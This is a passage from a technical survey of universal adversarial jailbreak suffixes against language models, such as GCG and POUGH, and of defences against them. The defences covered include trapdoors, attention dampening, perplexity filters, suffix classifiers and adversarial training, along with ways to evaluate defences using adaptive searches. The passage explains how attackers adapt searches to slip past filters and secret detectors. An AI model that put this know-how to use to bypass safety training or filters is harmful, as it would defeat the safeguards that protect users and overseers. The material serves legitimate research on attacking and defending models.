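However, every search on chat models used a single instruction, so the ranking doesn't show which method is best at finding one suffix that works for several instructions. With more instructions, a random swap is probably less likely to help overall, which could make the gradient more valuable. But gradients from different instructions may also conflict, which would make their sum less informative.

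The compute budget also affects how the methods rank. With 25 contexts, each step takes 25 times as much compute, so the same budget would allow GCG only 20 steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the methods on single instructions at a thirtieth of the full budget, which allows a similar number of steps. PAL still came first and HotFlip last, but the order in between changed considerably, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58.

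## Detecting and weakening a shared trigger

A suffix reused across many requests is easier to detect than one optimised for a single request, because the defender sees the same string repeatedly and can block it after the first few uses. A shared trigger also has to affect the model in much the same way whatever the request, so a defender can look for that effect even when the string is new.

A list of known trigger strings offers limited protection. Two *Neural Exec* searches on one model found equally effective triggers with few tokens in common, so a list containing only the first would miss the second. More useful defences rely on a property that different triggers share.

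### Trapdoors in a classifier

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, defended text classifiers against the 2019 search by planting weaknesses for it to find. Their method, DARCY, has four steps:

1. For each label, choose several words to serve as trapdoors.
2. Copy a sample of the training texts that have other labels, add the trapdoors, and give the copies the label under defence.
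3. Train the classifier on the original texts and the copies together.
4. Train a second, small network to recognise, from the output of the classifier's last layer, whether a text contains a trapdoor.

To protect the label "positive", for example, the defender might put "queen gambit" in front of negative film reviews and label them positive. The classifier learns to associate these words with positive reviews. A search for words that make negative reviews look positive then finds a very low loss at the trapdoor and tends to end there or nearby. The detector uses the classifier's output because the search may settle on a similar word, which string matching would miss.

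Le and colleagues tested DARCY on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and BERT, using four datasets of reviews, news and other short texts. It detected up to 99% of attacks and, in most cases, wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean texts. The classifiers' F1 scores on clean text changed by at most one percentage point. The largest classifier had 109 million parameters, so these figures are of historical interest.

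In a simpler defence, the defender runs the trigger search on their own model several times and trains a detector on the resulting triggers. This matched DARCY on three of the datasets against the unmodified 2019 search, because the search usually finds the same few triggers even from random starting words. It did worse on the SST film reviews, which Le and colleagues think contain too many dataset artefacts for a few searches to cover. Trapdoors help here because they draw the search to places the defender already knows.

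The DARCY paper also tested attackers who changed the search to avoid the strongest minima. On BERT, one trapdoor per label caught between 2% and 51% of these attacks, depending on the dataset. Five trapdoors caught 85% to 100%, with false alarms on 0.1% to 6.2% of clean texts. But when the attacker had the detector's weights and could include it in the search, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors, so DARCY's protection depends on keeping the detector secret.

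### Dampening attention to the suffix

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that GCG suffixes dominate the information reaching the final markers before a reply. It also tests a defence based on that finding, which requires neither training nor knowledge of which part of the input is the suffix.

In the notation used earlier, each input token $j$ contributes $a_{ij} v_j$ to the marker at position $i$. The defence ranks these contributions by their weights $a_{ij}$ across all layers and attention units together, multiplies the top 1% by 0.1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose that in one attention unit a suffix token has a weight of 0.7 and the request has the remaining 0.3. If the suffix token is in the top 1%, its weight falls to 0.07, and the request then accounts for about 80% of the total weight.

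The table gives the percentages for attack success and two measures of ordinary performance, without and with the defence. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to harmless instructions with those of an older model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
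| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif built each model's test set of 1,500 attacks to contain 60% successes, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases. The starting success rate is therefore the same for every model, and only the size of the drop is informative. Success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, while ordinary performance fell by at most 2.2 points.

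All the suffixes in this test came from searches on the undefended models. The results therefore show that the defence disables existing suffixes, but not how well it would work against an attacker who adapts by searching with the dampening switched on.

### Filters for improbable text

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure this. The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

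$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \log p(w_m \mid w_1, \dots, w_{m-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A filter rejects any input above a chosen threshold.

Perplexity easily separates prompts with ordinary GCG suffixes from plain requests. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between about 5.6 and 320 for plain requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench benchmark. Most prompts with suffixes that GCG optimised for Llama 2 were above 6,000. Prompts from AutoDAN, which produces readable text, ranged from 12 to 270, so no threshold could separate them from the plain requests.

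In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the attacker knows about the filter. Their filter uses counts from a trillion tokens of text, rather than a neural network, to estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. It then computes perplexity in a moving window of eight tokens, so that averaging over a long, ordinary request doesn't hide a short, strange suffix. They set the threshold at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

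This filter blocked almost all GCG suffixes from an ordinary search. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the search to the filter, GCG succeeded on an average of 24% of requests across ten open models, compared with 28% without a filter. The largest drop was on Llama-2-7B, from 36% to 24%. The success rate of PRS, a random search that places the suffix inside a handwritten template, fell from 89% to 82%.

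The high threshold partly explains the small effect. The filter uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 32,000, so the filter rejects only text that its counts predict worse than a uniform guess. A lower threshold would constrain the attacker more but also reject more legitimate text, such as code or unusual names.

Boreiko and colleagues note that a 2023 evaluation also let attackers adapt to perplexity filters and found low success rates, even on Vicuna-7B, which is easy to attack. They argue that these results gave a false sense of security, since their own stronger attacks succeeded.

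Perplexity filters don't catch fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited 3,000 attack records and found that a perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. These attacks work through their meaning and contain none of the optimised gibberish that the filter was designed to catch. Shared suffixes can also be fluent, as LARGO's were.

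Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, trained a small BERT classifier to detect the suffixes themselves. Their system splits a prompt into segments, labels each as ordinary or adversarial, and deletes the adversarial ones. They trained the classifier on about 70% of a set of 419,429 different suffixes, which came from GCG and two generators trained to imitate it. They report that the system cut attack success to below 4%. The classifier clearly learned to recognize suffixes from these sources, but this is weak evidence that it would detect suffixes from a search that takes the classifier into account.

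### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. The developer searches for suffixes that bypass the model's refusals, trains it to refuse prompts that contain them, and repeats the process on the updated model. To preserve ordinary performance, the loss also includes a term for harmless instructions.

Long suffixes make stronger attacks but take a lot of compute to find during training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short suffixes is enough to defend against long ones. They trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked the trained models with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting.

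Attack success was correlated with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. If the attacker uses a suffix four times as long, the defender only has to double the training length to keep the ratio the same. Fu and colleagues derived the relation for a much simplified transformer. For GCG, the correlation was above 0.7 on all five models, but for other searches it often disappeared, sometimes because training had already reduced their success to almost zero.

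Training took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token ones. The trained models gave somewhat worse answers to harmless instructions. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites the request for another, from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B. Training with longer suffixes did not reduce it further. Fu and colleagues suggest that attacks with and without suffixes work through different mechanisms.

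*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026), a preprint, examines an adaptive attacker in more detail. Its defence uses small trained networks to alter the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B wherever the application has marked text as untrusted, so that the model does not follow instructions there. This reduced the success rate of handwritten injections from 99.0% to 0.5%. But GCG, run on the defended model with the original 2023 settings, succeeded on 36 of 50 items (72%).

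Penman first tried to fix this by training the defence on a stored bank of GCG attacks. The defence learned to block those attacks, but new searches found others. Attacks found in one round rarely worked in the next, yet GCG's success rate fell no lower than 28% before rising again.

The version that worked better computed a new attack at every training step by adjusting embeddings directly instead of searching for tokens. The adjustments could be large enough to cover replacing any token with another. After 300 training steps, GCG succeeded on 7 of the 50 items (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 26%). In most of the seven, the model printed the attacker's marker text without otherwise obeying, so Penman counts only one or two as real obedience.

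Ordinary performance hardly changed on most measures, but the model's success at copying strings of random tokens exactly fell from 92.7% to 28.0%. The 14% figure also applies only to GCG. Another version of the model, trained in the same way, followed a planted instruction or false premise on 31.4% of 1,024 items when attacked by a language model trained to write injections.

### Testing a defence with a new search

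These studies mostly optimised a separate suffix for each item. A defender can instead run a multi-prompt search on the defended model. If the search finds a trigger that also works on held-out contexts, the weakness is general, and the defender can measure it on any number of new contexts without searching again.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) uses multi-prompt search to test a defence that labels every token with its source, such as the user or an external document, to stop text from an untrusted source from passing as an instruction. GCG and the *Neural Exec* search each ran for 2,000 steps to find triggers that work across two datasets. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defence reduced attack success from 50.7% to 1.4% for GCG and from 47.8% to 0.9% for *Neural Exec*.

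The strength of this evidence depends on whether the searches used the model with the defence or without it. The paper calls the attacks adaptive but describes them only as optimised against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could mean either. If the searches used the undefended model, the results show only that the defence blocks triggers optimised without it in place.

*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a defence against suffixes that transfer between models and tests it in two ways. The first test uses suffixes optimised on 20 other models. The second runs GCG afresh on the model under test, with and without the defence, for the same 100 requests. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral but only 5% of those to Llama-3-8B, so the defence could prevent at most five successes on Llama-3-8B.

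A low success rate can also mean that the search was too weak. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tests its models with ten-token suffixes and ten rounds of GCG, whereas Penman used 20 tokens and 500 steps. Half of the successful attacks on Penman's first defence needed about 69 steps or more, so a ten-step search would have found at most half of them. As a control, Penman ran the same search without the defence. It succeeded on all 50 items, usually at the first step, which shows that the search was working.

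A stored list of old suffixes is a poor test of a defence for a related reason. The suffixes came from searches on other models, or on the same model before the defence was added, and even small changes can disable them. The filter that Boreiko and colleagues tested would have looked almost perfect on such a list, yet GCG kept most of its success once the search took the filter into account. If the developer also trained on the list, the result doesn't show how well the defence handles new suffixes, just as a trigger's success rate on its training prompts doesn't show how well it works on new prompts. Old suffixes are still useful for checking, with little compute, that an update has not reopened a known weakness.

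Even a new search gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Penman has not yet tested the retrained defence with the stronger audits of Yang and colleagues, which use checkpoints saved during training.

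## Why fitting several prompts reduces overfitting, and when it does not

A trigger fitted to several contexts usually works better on new ones than one fitted to a single context. The table compares four searches that use many contexts with one that uses a single prompt.

| Search | What varies between contexts | Gradient | Verification | Test of success | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
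| Wallace and colleagues | Texts from one dataset | Average over a batch | Same batch | Wrong label, or exact false answer | Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%; false answers succeeded 31.6% to 48.3% of the time |
| Zou and colleagues | Requests, added one at a time | Sum after scaling each to unit norm | All active requests | Reasonable attempt at the request | 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 98% on Vicuna-7B |
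| Pasquini and colleagues | Task, surrounding text and planted instruction, redrawn at every step | Gradient of the combined loss | Same sample | Judge model finds that the reply carries out the instruction | 91% on average, about 95% on Llama-3-8B |
| Huang and colleagues (POUGH) | 50 varied prompts, added one at a time | Plain sum | All active prompts | Exact match with the target | 93.4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat (90.9% in the preprint) |
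| Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif | Nothing, as there is one instruction | Single gradient | Same instruction | Score of at least 0.65 from a trained classifier | Averages of 2.1% on Llama 3.1, 11.2% on Gemma 2 and 35.1% on Qwen2.5 |

The rows differ in model and success test as well as in the number of contexts, so comparisons within one study are better evidence. In the POUGH experiments, suffixes fitted to one prompt worked on less than 1% of new prompts on average. A suffix fitted to 10 prompts worked on 46.4%, and a suffix fitted to 50 worked on 92.6%.

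The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif also ran their equal-compute comparison without the attention term. None of the single-instruction suffixes was more universal than the suffix fitted to ten instructions on Gemma 2, but about a third were on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Fitting several prompts helps only if the search manages to fit them. On Llama 3.1, the single-instruction suffixes averaged only 2.1% universality, so the shared suffix that many of them beat must also have been weak.

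Some studies report no results on held-out requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient* (2025) fitted one suffix to 50 requests from each of four datasets and measured its success on those same requests. It reports success rates comparable to those of separate suffixes. This shows that one suffix can fit 50 requests, but not that it works on others.

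### What averaging removes

Consider one replacement token at one position in the trigger. Its estimated effect on the loss in context $i$ has two parts:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

$\mu$ is the average effect over all the contexts in which the trigger should work, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to context $i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the running example, a token related to German might lower the loss on every question, which would give it a strongly negative $\mu$. A token related to South America might lower it only on the question about Peru, so most of its effect there would be in $\varepsilon_i$.

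Averaging over $m$ contexts leaves $\mu$ unchanged. If the specific parts are independent, their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, or $\sigma/5$ for 25 contexts.

This matters because the search compares many tokens. Suppose one useful token has $\mu = -1$, the other 32,000 have $\mu = 0$, and the prompt-specific parts follow a normal distribution with $\sigma = 1$. On a single prompt, if the useful token's estimate equals its true effect, about 5,100 useless tokens will still have better estimates, so the useful token will miss a shortlist of 256. With 25 independent prompts, a useless token's average estimate would have to fall five standard deviations below its mean to overtake the useful token's, and probably none of the 32,000 would.

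The same reasoning applies to verification, where the search averages true losses instead of estimates. Because the gradient ranks tokens poorly, averaging the losses may do more to prevent overfitting than averaging the gradients. One could test this by computing the gradient on 25 prompts and verifying on one, then doing the reverse. None of the searches in the table separates the two effects.

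### Why similar prompts set a floor

The specific parts are not independent if the prompts resemble each other. Suppose every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right]$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $m = 25$, the bracket on the right is $0.3 + 0.028 = 0.328$. The standard deviation falls only to 57% of $\sigma$, compared with 20% for independent prompts. More prompts of the same kind hardly help, because the variance cannot fall below $r\sigma^2$, and even with 1,000 prompts it would be about 30% of $\sigma^2$.

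25 prompts with a correlation of 0.3 reduce the noise about as much as three independent ones. In the shortlist example, about 1,300 useless tokens would still have better estimates than the useful one.

Whether a feature shared by the training prompts counts as noise depends on which prompts the trigger has to work on. For example, 25 training prompts might all be trivia questions, and a token might exploit their common form. If the trigger only has to work on trivia questions, that token is useful and its effect belongs to $\mu$. If the trigger also has to work on requests for poems and code, the same effect is a correlated specific part, and averaging over trivia questions will not remove it.

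The clearest example is the POUGH experiment with 50 rewordings of one question. The average similarity between prompts was 0.79 for the rewordings and 0.31 for POUGH's own, more varied selection. If these were also the correlations between the prompt-specific parts of the gradients, the 50 rewordings would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent prompts and the varied set to about 3.1. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because similarity between prompts is not the same as correlation between gradients.

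The trigger for login pages that Johnson and colleagues optimised, which failed on most new pages, may have run into the same floor.

Refusals seem to be more uniform across topics. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* fitted a suffix to five prompts from each of four categories of harmful request, then tested it on four other categories. Training prompts generally scored higher than test prompts, but the suffix still had some effect in the new categories. If a model refuses many kinds of request in much the same way, even a narrow training set can produce a suffix that affects other kinds.

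### Tokens that help on average but harm some contexts

Because the search adds up the losses across prompts, it can accept a token swap that makes the trigger fail on one of them. Zou and colleagues fitted a suffix to 25 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it failed on three of them. Such conflicts between prompts may be the reason, although a longer search might have succeeded on all three.

A proof in *SEAL*, from October 2026, limits how much harm a swap can do in any one context. Take a single trigger position. Let $e^{(i)}$ be the embedding of the current token there in context $i$, $g^{(i)}$ the gradient at that embedding, and $\bar{g}$ the average gradient over the contexts. Replacing the token with $v$ is a step of $d_i = e_v - e^{(i)}$. The proof assumes that the loss is $\beta$-smooth around the current token, which means that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance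 moved. The loss in context $i$ then changes by

$$\Delta L_i \le \bar{g}^\top d_i + \|g^{(i)} - \bar{g}\|\,\|d_i\| + \frac{\beta}{2}\|d_i\|^2$$

The derivation starts from smoothness, which alone gives $\Delta L_i \le g^{(i)\top} d_i + \frac{\beta}{2}\|d_i\|^2$. Writing $g^{(i)}$ as $\bar{g} + (g^{(i)} - \bar{g})$ splits the first term in two. The part with the difference is at most $\|g^{(i)} - \bar{g}\|\,\|d_i\|$, which gives the middle term of the bound.

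The first term is the HotFlip estimate from the averaged gradient. The middle term grows with the difference between this context's gradient and the average, and the last term grows with the step length. Suppose the averaged gradient predicts a fall of 1, the step length is 0.5, and $\beta = 2$. If the context's gradient differs from the average by 1, the bound is $-1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$, so the swap is certain to help in this context. If the difference is 3, the bound is $+0.75$ and the swap may do harm.

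*SEAL* starts from a separate trigger for each context, so $e^{(i)}$ depends on $i$. In GCG, all contexts share one trigger, so $e^{(i)}$ is the same for all of them, but the proof still holds. It also holds for a context outside the search, because it doesn't require $g^{(i)}$ to be one of the averaged gradients. A swap is therefore safest on new prompts whose gradients are close to the training average.

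The bound is probably very loose in practice. The middle term is for the worst case, in which the disagreement points exactly along the step. Token embeddings in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a disagreement in a random direction would typically have only about one sixty-fourth of its length along the step. Replacing a token is also a large move, so the smoothness assumption may need such a large $\beta$ that the last term exceeds the other two. The proof gives reasons to prefer nearby tokens and positions where the gradients agree, but it does not predict the loss.

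Agreement between the training gradients is not enough for universality, either. Fifty rewordings of one question would probably have gradients that agree closely, so a swap that helps with one would help with most of the others. The bound would look good on all 50 but could still be poor for a prompt on another subject.

### What 25 training prompts can guarantee

Statistical learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, which makes no assumption about gradients. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the success rate of one fixed suffix on $n$ randomly drawn prompts is likely to be from its true rate. A search doesn't test one fixed suffix, however. It picks a suffix because it does well on those prompts. A union bound allows for this by adding up the chances that any possible suffix has a misleading rate. For suffixes of $\ell$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the following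 holds for all of them at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{training}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{true}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ell \ln |V| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000, 25 prompts and 95% confidence, the numerator is $207.5 + 3.0 = 210.5$ and the bound is $\sqrt{210.5/50} \approx 2.05$. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 and a bound of 2.05 guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 10,500 training prompts.

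Counting only the 256,000 candidates that the 2023 search verified would lower the bound to 0.56, which would still be useless. The bound would also be invalid, because the search used the same prompts to choose which candidates to verify.

The formula is more useful for the short triggers of 2019. Again assuming 32,000 possible words, it gives less than three percentage points for a single word fitted to 9,000 texts, which is about how many real SNLI texts Singla and colleagues used.

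Observed gaps are far smaller than the bound. The 2023 suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 88% of its training requests and 84% of 100 held-out ones. The held-out figure has a sampling error of about seven points at 95% confidence, so the true rate was probably between 77% and 91%, and the overfitting gap between about $-3$ and $+11$ points. These ranges assume that the 100 requests were independent draws, and near-duplicates in the benchmark would widen them.

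POUGH's suffixes have 128 tokens, which raises the bound for 50 prompts to 3.65. They still worked on an average of 93.4% of new prompts, so the average gap between training and new prompts was at most 6.6 points.

A held-out test gives a much better guarantee than a large training set. Once the search has finished, there is only one suffix to test, so the union bound is unnecessary. About 150 new prompts are enough to guarantee, with the same confidence, that the measured rate is at most 0.1 above the true rate.

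The bound is so weak because it has to cover every possible suffix, including any that happen to fit 25 prompts and fail on the rest. Such suffixes may be rare in practice. As a made-up example, suppose that one suffix in a million is strong and works on 90% of prompts, while the rest are weak and work on 10%, independently from prompt to prompt. Each added prompt then eliminates 90% of the remaining weak suffixes but only 10% of the strong ones. Among suffixes that work on one given prompt, only about one in 110,000 is strong. Among those that work on eight given prompts, 98% are.

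This filtering works only if the prompts are varied. The example shows why a few prompts can be enough, but we can't use it to predict how many, because a real search doesn't draw suffixes at random.

### Reconciling the results for single prompts

Huang and colleagues used GCG to optimise suffixes on one prompt at a time to force an exact sentence. These suffixes worked on an average of 0.6% of new prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* also used GCG on one prompt at a time, and its strongest suffixes overcame refusals on 20% to 60% of instructions.

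Much of the difference comes from selection. The 0.6% is an average over 50 suffixes, while the 20% to 60% is for the best of about 1,200, which Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif collected from 300 searches by also keeping intermediate versions. Comparing averages is fairer. In the table above, the average suffix worked on 2.1% to 35.1% of instructions, depending on the model, and the lowest of these is about 1.5 percentage points above 0.6%.

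The choice of model can also have a very large effect. The averages for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 differ 17-fold, even though the search, target and judge were the same. The POUGH preprint does not name the model behind the 0.6%. If it was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is hard to attack and was used in the main experiments, a low figure is unsurprising.

It is less clear how much the stricter success test, an exact match, contributes to the 0.6%. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* shows that even two looser tests can give very different results. One suffix fitted to 22 requests succeeded on 45.5% of them according to the HarmBench classifier, and on 95.5% according to a check for refusal phrases. Huang and colleagues report only exact matches, but they could measure the test's effect by scoring their 50 suffixes again with a looser rule, such as whether the reply contains the target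 sentence.

The target may be the most important difference, but none of these studies changes it alone. A suffix that forces a fixed sentence has to supply that sentence and stop the model from answering the user, while a suffix that overcomes a refusal only has to prevent the refusal, since the request supplies the subject. Wallace and colleagues thought in 2019 that no trigger could make a strong language model produce one specific text whatever the input, because the model would continue the user's text grammatically. POUGH later did this on chat models, but needed many training prompts.

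An exact target is not necessarily harder to reach in a single case. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG produced an exact string 57% of the time and overcame a refusal 56% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the optimised tokens were the whole prompt in the string experiment, with no user request to override. Still, the similar rates suggest that the difficulty is in making an exact reply work across prompts. A direct test would optimise suffixes for both targets on one model, using the same prompts and number of runs, and compare the averages.

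The amount of optimisation may also matter. *AnchorRep* tried single-prompt suffixes on 29 other harmful requests. The most universal suffix had a high loss of 2.04 but worked on 93.1% of them, more than any low-loss suffix. The paper's hypothesis is that long optimisation fits a suffix to the tokens of its source prompt. If so, suffixes optimised to produce exact sentences would overfit most, because they need a low loss to succeed even once.

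One suffix picked as the best of a group is weak evidence that further optimisation makes suffixes less universal. The paper also found that suffixes optimised for only ten steps worked on 30% of other prompts on Mistral. This shows that universality can appear early, but not that further steps reduce it. Measuring the same suffixes' success on held-out prompts at regular intervals during the search would show whether it eventually falls.
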